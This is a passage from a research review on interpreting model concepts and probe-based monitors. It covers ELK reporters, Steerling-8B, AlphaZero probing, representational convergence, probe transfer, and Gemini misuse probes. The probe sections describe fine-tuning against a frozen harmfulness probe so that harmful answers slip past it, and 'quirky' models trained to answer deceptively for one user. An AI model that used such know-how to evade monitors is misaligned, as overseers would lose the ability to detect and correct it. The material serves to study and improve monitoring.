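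They were more willing to accept extra costs for the reporter than for the predictor. If training the predictor costs 100 and training the reporter costs 10, doubling the reporter's cost raises the total from 110 to 120, or about 9%. Restricting the predictor's concepts could raise the total far more, because it might rule out the most efficient way of reasoning.

The objection would no longer hold if human concepts helped the predictor. In another idea from the contest, the predictor would translate its view of a situation into human terms, pass it to a second AI that reasons with human concepts, and use that AI's conclusions in its own forecast. A human simulator would gain nothing from this, because it would already have done the reasoning needed to work out what a person would believe.

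The Alignment Research Center answered that a false description might be even more useful to the predictor than a true one. The predictor could describe a room where a computer is running a calculation the predictor needs, and where later events depend on the computer's output. The second AI would then do the calculation to forecast those events. The predictor would get its result, although the room it described had almost no connection to the real one.

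### A language model with built-in concepts

Madsen and colleagues tried to measure the practical drawbacks of using human-compatible concepts. They built Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that has a list of concepts built into its computation. They made the list by extracting more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents, then used it to label over a trillion tokens of text. They trained the model on about 1.35 trillion tokens to fill in hidden words and recognise the labelled concepts at the same time.

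Just before the model produces its output, it splits the activation *h* into three parts:

*h = k + u + ε*.

Here *k* is a weighted sum of directions for the labelled concepts, *u* is a similar sum for roughly 100,000 unlabelled concepts that the model learns on its own, and *ε* is the remainder. In the finished model, at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts contribute at a time. The final step is linear, so the score of each output word is exactly the sum of contributions from *k*, *u* and *ε*. If a word scores 10, 5 might come from labelled concepts, 4 from unlabelled ones and 1 from the remainder.

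This decoder is part of its target model and trains with it. The model uses the same concept directions to produce its output, so the decoder cannot become outdated through drift the way a separate probe can.

To test whether the concept layer reduces performance more in larger models, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without it over a thousandfold range of computing power. They concluded that the layer reduces performance by a small, fixed amount. The comparison somewhat favors the larger models, however, because the concept list is the same at every size. The layer takes up 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone but only 4% in Steerling-8B. The smallest models therefore perform unusually badly, which makes improvement with scale look steeper than it is. Madsen and colleagues had used the smaller models to forecast a prediction error of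 2.61 for Steerling-8B, but its actual error was 2.72.

On seven standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% before instruction training. Six open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, ranged from 48.2% to 67.3%. Their mean was 57.8%, so Steerling-8B was about 11% lower in relative terms. The gap was wider after instruction training, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on a set of six benchmarks and five other models had a mean of 45.4%. These comparisons don't isolate how much the concepts lower Steerling-8B's scores, because the models also differ in training data and computing power.

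Madsen and colleagues found more direct evidence that relying on concepts can limit a model when they removed the remainder *ε*, which forced every prediction through the concepts. The model lost enough capability that they put *ε* back. Before instruction training, concepts accounted for about 88% of the contributions to the model's output scores. That figure includes unlabelled concepts, which someone still has to interpret, so people may not be able to read all of that 88%.

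A concept's label can also be incomplete. The activation for "sports" might carry hidden information about gender, for example, because that helps the model predict words. To discourage this, the developers replaced the model's estimates of the labelled concepts with the correct labels, always at the start of training and about half the time later. They phased out these replacements before the end of training because correct labels aren't available when people use the model.

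Later training also weakened the separation between labelled and unlabelled concepts. The developers had trained the two groups to carry different information, and tracked their overlap with a measure that is zero when the groups are linearly independent. The overlap stayed low for most of the main training run but rose sharply in the final third. Smaller trial runs had shown no sign of this rise. A revised training stage reduced the overlap from 1.91 to 1.55, but instruction training then raised it to 2.86. A built-in decoder can therefore become harder to interpret as training continues, although the developers could detect the change in this case.

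Steerling-8B doesn't show what would happen with concepts that no person has. Its labelled concepts come from existing documents, so a new one would have to go into the unlabelled group or the remainder. A model with these benchmark scores probably has few such concepts, if any. The results suggest that relying on familiar concepts may not reduce performance much at this scale, but Christiano and his co-authors' objection was about models that predict better with unfamiliar ones.

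### Freezing, updating and retraining a probe

The closest experiment to the sequence of reporters, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), used probes. It started with two language models that comply with harmful requests, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusals had been removed. The researchers fitted a probe to distinguish harmful from harmless text, then fine-tuned each model for 50 steps to lower the probe's score on the model's own answers. A penalty limited how far the model could depart from its original behaviour.

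They compared three ways of treating the probe. The frozen probe never changed. The continuously updated probe kept its current weights and trained for another 2,000 steps after each change to the model. The retrained probe started from scratch each time, using the original schedule of 5,000 steps. Over 50 changes to the model, updating took 100,000 training steps and retraining took 250,000.

After fine-tuning, the researchers fitted a new linear probe to each model to see whether the information was still there. These are the new probe's AUC scores at the best layer when the training signal came from a single linear probe.

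| Probe used during fine-tuning | Harmful compliance | Fresh probe on Mistral | Fresh probe on Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | High | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | Stayed high | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Continuously updated | Fell | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Retrained from scratch | Fell | 0.88 | 0.90 |

With the frozen probe, the activations for harmful and harmless answers shifted in the same direction across the probe's threshold, and the probe stopped flagging harmful answers even though the models still gave them. The two groups remained separate, so a newly trained probe could still distinguish them. This resembles the earlier example in which an update added 3 to every score, except that here the scores fell.

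The updated and retrained probes followed the changing activations, and their directions turned by as much as 90 degrees. Harmful compliance fell in both cases, though many of the new answers were garbled or useless. The information remained about as readable as before, but retraining from scratch left some later layers harder to read. When 16 non-linear probes supplied the training signal, the fresh linear probe's AUC fell by 0.02 to 0.04. In a separate test of honesty on Qwen3-14B, a fresh probe scored 0.99 before fine-tuning with continuously updated probes and 0.98 or 0.99 afterward.

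Because the probe was part of the training signal, training directly rewarded moving activations to where the frozen probe would miss them. Ordinary capability growth involves no such reward, so a frozen probe may keep working longer than it did here. However, the fine-tuning was brief and was not meant to add capability, so the models had little opportunity to develop a new mode of prediction.

The experiment supports the sequence proposal's claim about drift, since a decoder that started from its previous weights kept up as well as one trained from scratch. It doesn't show that a decoder stays honest through small updates, because the probes learned only from examples that people could label.

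It can be hard to tell a direct translator from a human simulator. In one case, a fine-tuned Llama model reinterpreted a request about bombs and wrote a dessert recipe, but a fresh probe still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* takes this as a sign that the harmful concept is still detectable in the model. However, a probe that had only learned to react to alarming words would also have scored "bomb" highest.

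## Whether a model's concepts change as it passes human level

The fine-tuned models in the probe experiment gained no new abilities, so the experiment could not show whether a model drops human concepts as it improves. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, is a better test because it started with random chess moves and became much stronger than the best human players by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. People have named and debated chess concepts for centuries, so researchers know what to look for in the network.

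### Probing AlphaZero throughout its training

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a forecast of the game's result. The search uses the network to examine many continuations, and training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search rates highest and the game's result. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) studies the network without the search. The network's main part has 20 layers and, like a language model, a residual stream.

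The preprint *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) treats a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. One function gives 1 if the player to move has two bishops and 0 otherwise. Others record whether that player is in check or can capture the opposing queen. The researchers wrote 116 functions themselves. They took the rest, 93 by the preprint's count, from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that judges a position by adding up terms for things like material and threats.

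McGrath and colleagues saved the network at many points during a million training steps. They fitted a new linear probe for each concept at each layer of each saved network. They took positions from 100,000 human games and scored each probe on positions it had not seen in training. For numerical concepts, the score was r², the share of the variation in the concept's value that the probe predicts. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

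To separate what the network had learned from what a probe could work out by itself, the researchers also fitted probes to the raw position, before any layer had processed it, and to a network with random weights. For many concepts, both of these controls did badly. Probes on the trained network also did badly until about 32,000 training steps, when their accuracy began to rise quickly. Accuracy increased from layer to layer over roughly the first ten layers and then stayed level. The researchers inferred that the later layers either select moves or compute something outside the list of concepts being tested.

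Stockfish's total score, its overall judgement of a position, followed this pattern. According to the preprint, r² exceeded 0.75 from layer 10 onwards at 64,000 training steps and levelled off at about 128,000 steps. The most accurate probe was the one at layer 10 after the full million steps, when AlphaZero was at its strongest.

### Concepts that became harder to read

Some parts of Stockfish's evaluation became harder to decode from AlphaZero late in its training. McGrath and colleagues report that a probe for Stockfish's "threats" term first became more accurate and then less so as AlphaZero improved. After about 100,000 steps, another term became harder to predict from the later layers. The published article calls this term the material score, while the preprint calls it imbalance, which is Stockfish's adjustment for particular combinations of pieces. Since this decline was confined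 to later layers, the network may have finished using the information in earlier ones.

The decline in the threats score is harder to interpret, because Stockfish's formula is only one rough definition of a threat. Suppose it gives four positions the scores 0, 0, 2 and 2, and an early network represents exactly these numbers, so a probe gets an r² of 1. With more training, the network detects a threat in the second position and a defence in the fourth, both of which the formula misses. It now represents the threats as 0, 1, 2 and 1. The best linear probe for Stockfish's scores falls to an r² of 0.5, even though the network represents threats more accurately than before.

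There is some evidence that AlphaZero's concepts differ from Stockfish's. McGrath and colleagues looked at the most extreme 0.05% of errors made by their best probe for Stockfish's total score. In 12 of these positions the probe's estimate was more favourable to White than Stockfish's own, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula scores the pieces as they stand, while AlphaZero's activations seem to reflect the imminent capture.

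The researchers refitted every probe, so they measured whether each concept was still linearly readable, not whether an old probe would still have worked. A probe from step 64,000 might have failed completely on the final network. Their test positions also came from human games, where human concepts are most likely to apply. AlphaZero's own games can lead to positions that people rarely reach.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) tested a different chess network, a transformer, on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns so that memorised openings don't help. Concept recognition became significantly less accurate, which the paper interprets as a sign that the network's grasp of human concepts was shallow. But a decoder fitted on ordinary chess could also lose accuracy on Chess960 because of distribution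 shift, even if nothing was wrong with the network's concepts.

### Finding concepts that human games lack

A probe can find only concepts that someone has already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked instead for concepts AlphaZero has that people lack. They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart in strength, preferred different moves. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it considered and rejected.

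They assumed that the chosen line was better because it involved more of some concept, and that this concept was a direction *v* in the network's activations. If *z*⁺ is the activation at some point in the chosen line and *z*⁻ the activation at the same depth in a rejected line, *v* must satisfy

*v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻*

at every depth. Among the directions that do, the method picks the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at or near zero. For plans that work by preventing something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

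The researchers first tested the method on concepts that people had already labelled. At layer 19, the directions it found ranked new examples correctly 99% of the time for concepts describing which pieces were on the board, 92% for a standard set of strategic themes, and 76% for Stockfish's concepts. When the researchers pushed the network's activations along some of the strategic directions, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on those themes. This shows that the network can use these directions to choose moves, which a successful probe alone cannot show.

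Many of the candidate directions represented known ideas or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice, first for teachability. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating a candidate concept, and trained it on some of these positions. They then checked whether it improved on others, and by more than a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

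The second filter was for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activations on 17,184 positions from human games and as many from AlphaZero's own games. At layer 19, the activations from human games varied along 7,857 independent directions and those from AlphaZero's games along 8,269, although the human positions were slightly more varied as raw inputs. A concept counted as novel if directions from AlphaZero's games consistently reconstructed it better than the same number of directions from human games. This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

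The novelty filter uses AlphaZero's representation of human games, which doesn't capture what players considered but never played. A concept could therefore pass as "novel" even though strong players know it, because they seldom get to use it.

### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all among the best players in the world, then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. One was rated between 2600 and 2700, and the other three between 2700 and 2800. They first solved four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

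| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying | Additional puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 3 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 2 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 1 of 16 |

The four players found AlphaZero's move in a combined 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 52 afterwards. All four improved, but the fourth did so by only one puzzle. Schut and colleagues note that the puzzles may have differed in difficulty, which matters a lot with so few. There was also no comparison group that studied other AlphaZero games, so some of the gain could come from getting used to AlphaZero's style in general.

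The grandmasters' comments make it more plausible that they learned something specific. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, provoking Black to advance a pawn, then retreated the bishop to that same square. The pawn's advance weakened the position of Black's king, which in one continuation made a queen sacrifice worthwhile for White. The grandmaster called the idea clever after seeing it. On puzzles based on this concept, the same grandmaster solved none of four before studying and two of four new ones afterwards.

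One grandmaster did not learn another concept, which involved giving up material to gain space on the board. The grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson, but missed some of the reasoning behind it, and chose a different move from AlphaZero's in a new puzzle after the lesson. Schut and colleagues suggest that people prioritize familiar rules, such as getting the king to safety early, whereas AlphaZero weighs the same considerations differently. Some grandmasters mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then rejected it.

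Both the bishop idea and the space idea were also related to familiar concepts, including space, king safety and rook activity. The new part was mainly how AlphaZero combined these concepts and when it gave them weight. A decoder with entries for all the familiar concepts would have described each one correctly but could still have missed how AlphaZero's plan combined them.

### What the teachability filter leaves out

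The study by Schut and colleagues shows that people can learn at least some concepts that a superhuman system developed on its own. This counts against the view that anything beyond human knowledge must also be beyond human understanding. But the study included only concepts that had already passed a test of teachability, so we can't infer from it how common learnable concepts are.

The 97.6% of candidates that the filter rejected probably include many accidental patterns that were never concepts, so the figure does not measure how many of AlphaZero's concepts are beyond people. The rejected candidates may also include real concepts that an earlier AlphaZero could not learn from a few examples, which would matter most for a decoder. The method also misses any concept that does not correspond to a single direction in one layer.

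Passing the filter doesn't guarantee that people can learn a concept either, because the student was another AlphaZero. It had the same architecture as its teacher and much of the same training, so it may easily learn some concepts that a person could not.

The grandmasters learned from examples, without anyone naming or defining the concept. A decoder might likewise handle an unfamiliar concept by showing people where it applies and letting them work out the rest. This requires people skilled enough to learn from the examples. In chess, what they have learned can also be checked against a clear standard, AlphaZero's preferred line, but nobody has an equivalent standard for a question like whether a model is deceiving its developers.

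### Olah's curve

The chess studies bear on Olah's guess, as Hubinger reported it, that a model's concepts become crisper up to about human level and alien after that. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* presents this as the last part of a longer curve showing how easily people can interpret models. The curve starts high because people can directly read the coefficients of the simplest models, such as linear regression, and it dips for somewhat larger models before it rises. It is a sketch of Olah's expectations and is not based on measurements.

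The first million steps of AlphaZero's training fit the rising part but don't show a general fall after it, since the total score was most readable at the end. The threats score became less readable, which might be an early sign of a general fall but could equally mean that AlphaZero had developed a better version of the same concept. McGrath and colleagues plotted their results against training steps rather than playing strength, so the plots don't show when AlphaZero surpassed human players.

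Probing for a fixed list of human concepts is a poor way to detect the fall, because the probes would not lose accuracy if the network merely added new concepts. Researchers would instead have to measure how much of the network's computation the human concepts account for. Probe accuracy stopped rising in AlphaZero's later layers, which hints that some of the computation lies outside the list, but McGrath and colleagues could not say how much.

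Hubinger himself doubted the final part of the curve. He thought it assumed an unaided human overseer, and that with AI assistance readability might keep rising, or at least level off. Olah also expected a full human-readable account of a network to be possible, but perhaps as long as the code for the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. If so, people would need a lot of help to read it even before the concepts became unfamiliar.

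### Whether capable models converge

A more optimistic view is that concepts come from the world, so any sufficiently capable mind will find roughly the same ones. The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls a version of this the natural abstraction hypothesis. For example, a gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but its effects on distant objects depend almost entirely on a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. A person and an AI system that both needed to predict the gas would have good reason to represent those quantities. AlphaZero independently discovered many human chess concepts, as this view would predict.

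Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as vision models and language models get larger, their representations increasingly place the same things close together. They proposed that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they called "platonic" after Plato's theory of ideal forms.

Their measure of agreement compares nearest neighbours. Suppose researchers give a vision model photographs of 101 things and give a language model captions for the same photographs. The dog's two nearest neighbours are the wolf and the fox in the vision model's activations, and the wolf and the cat in the language model's. The models share one neighbour out of two, so the dog scores 0.5. The researchers then average the scores for all 101 items. Two models that arranged the items at random would score about 0.02, because each neighbour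 in one model would have a 2-in-100 chance of being a neighbour in the other.

This procedure uses only distances within each model, so it can compare models whose activations have different lengths. For the same reason, a high score is weak evidence that a decoder will transfer. The quarter turn that reduced a probe to chance in the earlier example leaves every prompt with the same neighbours, so the two versions of the model get a perfect score.

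Rotation is a mild problem, because engineers could learn the rotation and correct for it. But two models can give items the same neighbours even when no rotation would align them. If one model places nine items along a straight line and another places them in the same order along a wide U, each item has the same neighbours in both. A linear probe can pick out the middle three items in the second model, because a straight cut separates the bottom of the U from its arms. No linear probe can do this in the first model, because any single cut leaves at least one end of the line on the same side as the middle.

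### Criticisms of the convergence claim

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) accepts that different models learn surprisingly similar representations, but reports that the link between similarity and performance appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure. This casts doubt on the claim that better models converge in every important respect, because if they did, other reasonable measures should show the same trend.

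The size of the models can also distort measurements of convergence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) challenged the hypothesis on technical grounds. As *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) reads it, some of the apparent convergence may come from accidental correlations, more of which become possible as models grow. This is easiest to see with a measure that fits a linear map from one model to another. If each activation has 4,000 numbers and researchers compare only 1,000 items, the map can usually match any set of targets perfectly, including random ones. A fair test has to compare the score with the one unrelated representations of the same size would get.

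*The Concept of Representation in ML* adds the philosophical objection that correlation alone does not settle what a representation is about. If part of a network is active for horses and also for cows seen on a dark night, it might represent horses and sometimes make mistakes, or it might represent "horse or cow in the dark". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. The SmartVault raises a similar problem, because a reporter might track the diamond or might track "diamond or flawless photograph". Two models could agree completely about which inputs are neighbours and both treat the photograph as a diamond.

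Critics also disagree with Huh and colleagues about what the models are supposed to be converging on. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) defends the claim that representations align, but rejects the Platonic explanation. Huh and colleagues describe reality as a probability distribution over events, and a distribution is not itself a representation, so representations can't converge to it. Their more precise proposal is that the dot product of two events' vectors should equal the pointwise mutual information,

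PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))].

If two events each occur 10% of the time and are unrelated, they occur together 1% of the time and their PMI is log 1, which is 0. If they occur together 5% of the time, it is log 5, or about 1.6. PMI gives the models a definite target for the dot products of their vectors. But rotating all of a model's vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged, so two models could both meet the target exactly and still need different decoders.

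*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) makes the same allowance explicit by stating the hypothesis as convergence "up to some transform". Which transforms are allowed is important for decoders. Some comparison methods ignore shifts, rotations and changes of scale. Sparse dictionaries, however, are based on the assumption that only a few underlying concepts are active at a time. If correct, this assumption rules out most rotations, because a rotated description would usually need many active entries where the original needed few.

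### Resembling models, resembling people and keeping a decoder

The convergence debate is mostly about whether models resemble each other, but models that do may still not resemble people. Two superhuman chess programs might both choose a plan that no grandmaster would consider, and a high neighbour score between them would not help a person understand it.

McGrath and colleagues' probes are more direct evidence of a resemblance to people, at least for the concepts they tested. Researchers have also looked for human concepts in other game-playing systems. Lovering, Forde and colleagues, in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, probed AlphaZero networks that play the board game Hex, and *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* probed another superhuman chess engine. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes comparing language models with recordings of brain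 activity. If brains and models approach the same representation of reality, whatever brings models closer to it should also bring them closer to brains. Such a test can show a resemblance on material that people understand, but it leaves open whether the resemblance holds on material they don't.

A decoder may fail on a later version of a model even if the model keeps its human concepts, because their representations can drift. None of the AlphaZero results shows whether a decoder would transfer, because McGrath and colleagues fitted new probes at each stage and Schut and colleagues worked with the finished network. A direct test would run a probe from one stage of AlphaZero's training unchanged on later stages. Convergence would still help a developer who is willing to refit the decoder, since the old list of concepts would remain useful and a translation between the old and new models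 would be more likely to exist.

### Self-play and human text

The chess results are hard to apply to language models because AlphaZero was trained differently. McGrath and colleagues point out that earlier networks with human-like concepts had learned from data that people produced, whereas AlphaZero had not. A language model has to predict what people write, so it needs human concepts however capable it becomes. Those concepts can therefore be expected to stay readable for longer than they would in a system that learned without human data.

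A successful probe is harder to interpret in a language model than in AlphaZero. AlphaZero doesn't need to represent what people believe about chess, so when a probe finds the concept of check, the concept is presumably AlphaZero's own. A language model represents the beliefs of the people whose writing it predicts. A probe that finds a human concept there may have found the model's representation of how people think, while the model relies on something else to reach its own conclusions.

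Chess is also an easier case because its rules define the pieces and squares, and AlphaZero receives the location of every piece as input. AlphaZero can develop strange plans, but it cannot develop a model of the board that leaves out queens, so it cannot produce the most severe ontology mismatch, in which the predictor's model of the world has no diamonds in it. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the journal version of Schut and colleagues' work, adds that the long history of chess gives a well-defined estimate of what people know. Few other subjects offer that.

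Developers train language models on human text, but also reward them for solving problems in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the result. This training can reward a model for using an idea that nobody has written down, much as self-play did for AlphaZero. The chess studies are most relevant to this kind of training, although AlphaZero, unlike a language model, started it without any human concepts.

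## Probes trained on easy questions and read on hard ones

The chess researchers fitted new probes whenever the network changed. Other experiments keep the network fixed and apply one probe to inputs unlike those it was trained on. Developers of very capable models may have to use probes this way, because people can label only the questions they can answer. According to the 2021 report, a decoder trained on those labels might be a human simulator. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran one of the first direct tests in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*.

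### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

The test needed models that contain the right answer but give a wrong one. Mallen and colleagues made them by fine-tuning open models on prompts that included a name. The models learned to answer correctly when the name was Alice and to make a particular mistake when it was Bob. In addition problems, a sum counts as true under Bob's rule only if its first digit is one too high, so the model marks "34 + 25 = 59" as true for Alice and false for Bob. On questions about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Bob's answer depends only on whether negation words such as "not" and "never" appear. They made 96 of these "quirky" models from eight base models and 12 sets of questions.

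The researchers trained linear probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. On Alice's prompts the correct answer is also the model's answer, so a probe can succeed by tracking either one. On Bob's prompts the two often differ, so a probe that tracks the correct answer remains accurate, while one that tracks the model's output reproduces Bob's mistakes. In the most demanding version, they trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

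Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by

share recovered = (probe's AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the AUC of a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the AUC of a probe trained on the correct answers to Alice's prompts. In the easy-to-hard test, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best type of probe scored 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap (calculated from unrounded scores). When trained on Alice's questions at every difficulty, it recovered 89%.

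Most of the remaining gap arose because the probes trained on Alice's easy questions missed some information that the model still represented on Bob's prompts. A probe trained on correct labels for Bob's prompts reached an AUC of about 0.862, against 0.867 for Alice's, so nearly all of the information was still there.

Results also depended on the layer. Probes on middle layers usually followed the truth, but some on later layers followed the output and so made Bob's mistakes. A developer who has only easy, truthful examples can't check directly which layers have probes that follow the truth. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe did almost as well on Alice's examples as the best layer's probe.

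Contrast-consistent search trains a probe without labels, so the probe can learn from hard questions too. It looks for a direction that gives opposite scores to a statement and its negation. It recovered 54% of the gap when it trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when it trained on everything. It was also sensitive to wording. When the researchers varied the phrasing of the questions on one base model, Mistral 7B, the share it recovered fell from 67% to about zero, while the best supervised probe fell only from 87% to 83%.

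Mallen and colleagues also tried a simple version of the anomaly detection the Alignment Research Center had proposed. They recorded the outputs of the probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the outputs on each new question departed from that pattern. The best detectors separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUC of 0.95. They did worst on the question sets where fine-tuning had barely changed the model's answers, which suggests that they were responding to more than the name.

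The share recovered rose with the capability of the base model, which is encouraging. But the largest model had 12 billion parameters, and these 2023 models generally could not produce answers that people would struggle to check. In four of the 12 question sets, the prompt also asked what Bob *thinks*, for instance whether he thinks a city is a capital. An answer that follows Bob's rule is not really false in those sets, so they are a weaker imitation of a model that misleads people.

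### From general knowledge to graduate science

Later work used much larger models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, partway through a model's reasoning, which of four options it would finally choose. They trained the probes on questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and then applied them to GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

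Attention probes learn how much weight to give each token as well as how to score it. On MMLU, the best attention probe for DeepSeek-R1 predicted the model's answer 88% of the time, compared with 32% for a linear probe. On GPQA-Diamond, the attention probe scored 67.77% without further training and 67.78% after fine-tuning on GPQA questions. For GPT-OSS 120B, the figures were 50.74% and 50.95%. Guessing would give about 25%.

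The near-ties are weak evidence that the MMLU probes carried over without loss. Boppana and colleagues fine-tuned the probes on only 19 questions and used a very small learning rate, so each training step changed the weights very little. At the same learning rate, probes trained from scratch on thousands of MMLU questions stayed at chance. The fine-tuning may therefore have barely changed the probes.

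The fall from 88% to 68% doesn't show that the probe failed either, because these scores average over every point in the reasoning, and on a difficult question the model may not have settled on an answer until late. Boppana and colleagues also interrupted the models and made them answer at once. On GPQA-Diamond these forced answers, like the probe's predictions, often differed from the final answer early on and came closer to it as the reasoning continued, so some of the information was probably not yet there for the probe to read. GPT-OSS does show signs of a real loss in transfer, though, because the forced answers were right more often than the probe when the two disagreed, and the probe became overconfident.

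The probe in this experiment also had an easier task than identifying the truth. It had to predict the model's own answer, right or wrong, so that answer could serve as the label for any question, however hard. A developer could collect such labels for any future model. But a probe that predicts a model's answer cannot reveal that the answer is wrong, and it would have counted as a failure in the test with Alice and Bob.

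### Whether a program works

Researchers can label computer programs as correct or incorrect by running tests. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* by Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), two models wrote programs and then answered, with a single yes or no, whether each program was correct. One set of probes predicted whether the program passed its tests, and another predicted whether the model's answer was right. These labels differ when, for example, a model correctly rejects a broken program.

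The researchers trained probes on LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithmic puzzles, and applied them to BigCodeBench, whose practical tasks use software libraries. For comparison, they trained other probes on BigCodeBench itself. These are the AUC scores of the linear probes.

| Model and property | LiveCodeBench only | Carried over to BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench only |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, verdict | 0.829 | 0.478 | 0.507 |
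| Qwen3-Coder-30B, verdict | 0.699 | 0.480 | 0.639 |
| gpt-oss-20b, program | 0.793 | 0.575 | 0.649 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, program | 0.844 | 0.656 | 0.688 |

The fall from 0.829 to 0.478 is the largest, but even a probe trained on BigCodeBench did hardly better than chance there. Either the information was missing or a linear probe could not find it with the examples available. Qwen3-Coder is a clearer case of failed transfer, because a new probe reached 0.639 while the old one was at chance.

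Changing the programming language reduced probe performance less. When Campos and colleagues trained verdict probes on programs in one language and tested them on another, the average AUC fell by 0.093 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.106 for gpt-oss-20b.

Probes for program correctness retained more of their performance on the new benchmark, largely because their scores tracked which problems the model tends to fail. A probe can get a high AUC this way even if it cannot separate working programs from broken ones for the same problem. Suppose a model writes ten programs for each of two problems, and nine work for the easy problem but only one for the hard one. A probe that gives every program for the easy problem the same high score and every program for the hard problem the same low score has an AUC of 0.90, counting ties as half.

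Qwen3-Coder's probes came close to this. A probe that read the activations before the model had written any code scored 0.891, and one that read them as the model judged the finished program scored 0.886. When the second probe ranked programs written for the same problem, its AUC was only 0.553.

With gpt-oss-20b, the probe had learned something about the programs themselves, but it lost much of this when the language changed. Its AUC for ranking programs within a problem fell from 0.772 to 0.609. The AUC of a probe given only the problem fell from 0.720 to 0.669. Problem difficulty, the correlate, carried over better than the property the probe was meant to detect.

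Campos and colleagues tried to make probes more reliable by restricting them to directions the model uses. They looked for six directions whose values, when copied from one program's activation into another's, also transfer the model's yes-or-no verdict. On Qwen3-Coder's verdicts, the score of a probe confined to these directions fell by only 0.031 when the language changed, about a third of the ordinary probe's loss. But its score fell from 0.740 to 0.485 when the probe was moved from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench, and the method had no clear advantage on gpt-oss-20b.

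### Long prompts in Gemini

Google DeepMind met a different problem with its probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that hid a harmful request among hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code. The simplest probe, which averages its score over all tokens, missed almost every attack.

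For example, suppose ten harmful tokens score 10 each and ordinary tokens score −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average score is 0.1, which is above a threshold of zero. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens with the same ten harmful tokens, the average is about −1, so the probe raises no alarm, even though the activations of the harmful tokens may be just as easy to read as before.

To fix this, Kramár and colleagues computed an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and used the highest result. In the example, the best window scores 10 at either length. But a long prompt has more windows, so harmless text has more chances to score highly by accident.

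| Probe | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe using only its highest token scores | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Attention within rolling windows | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The rolling-window probe was trained without long prompts but performed almost as well as the probe trained on them. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much because their activations did not fit in the processors' memory.

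The misses also depend on the threshold, which Kramár and colleagues set using short prompts. The ordinary attention probe flagged few of the long prompts that contained an attack and almost none of those that didn't. Its scores may have fallen for all long prompts, and if so, a lower threshold could have caught some of the missed attacks.

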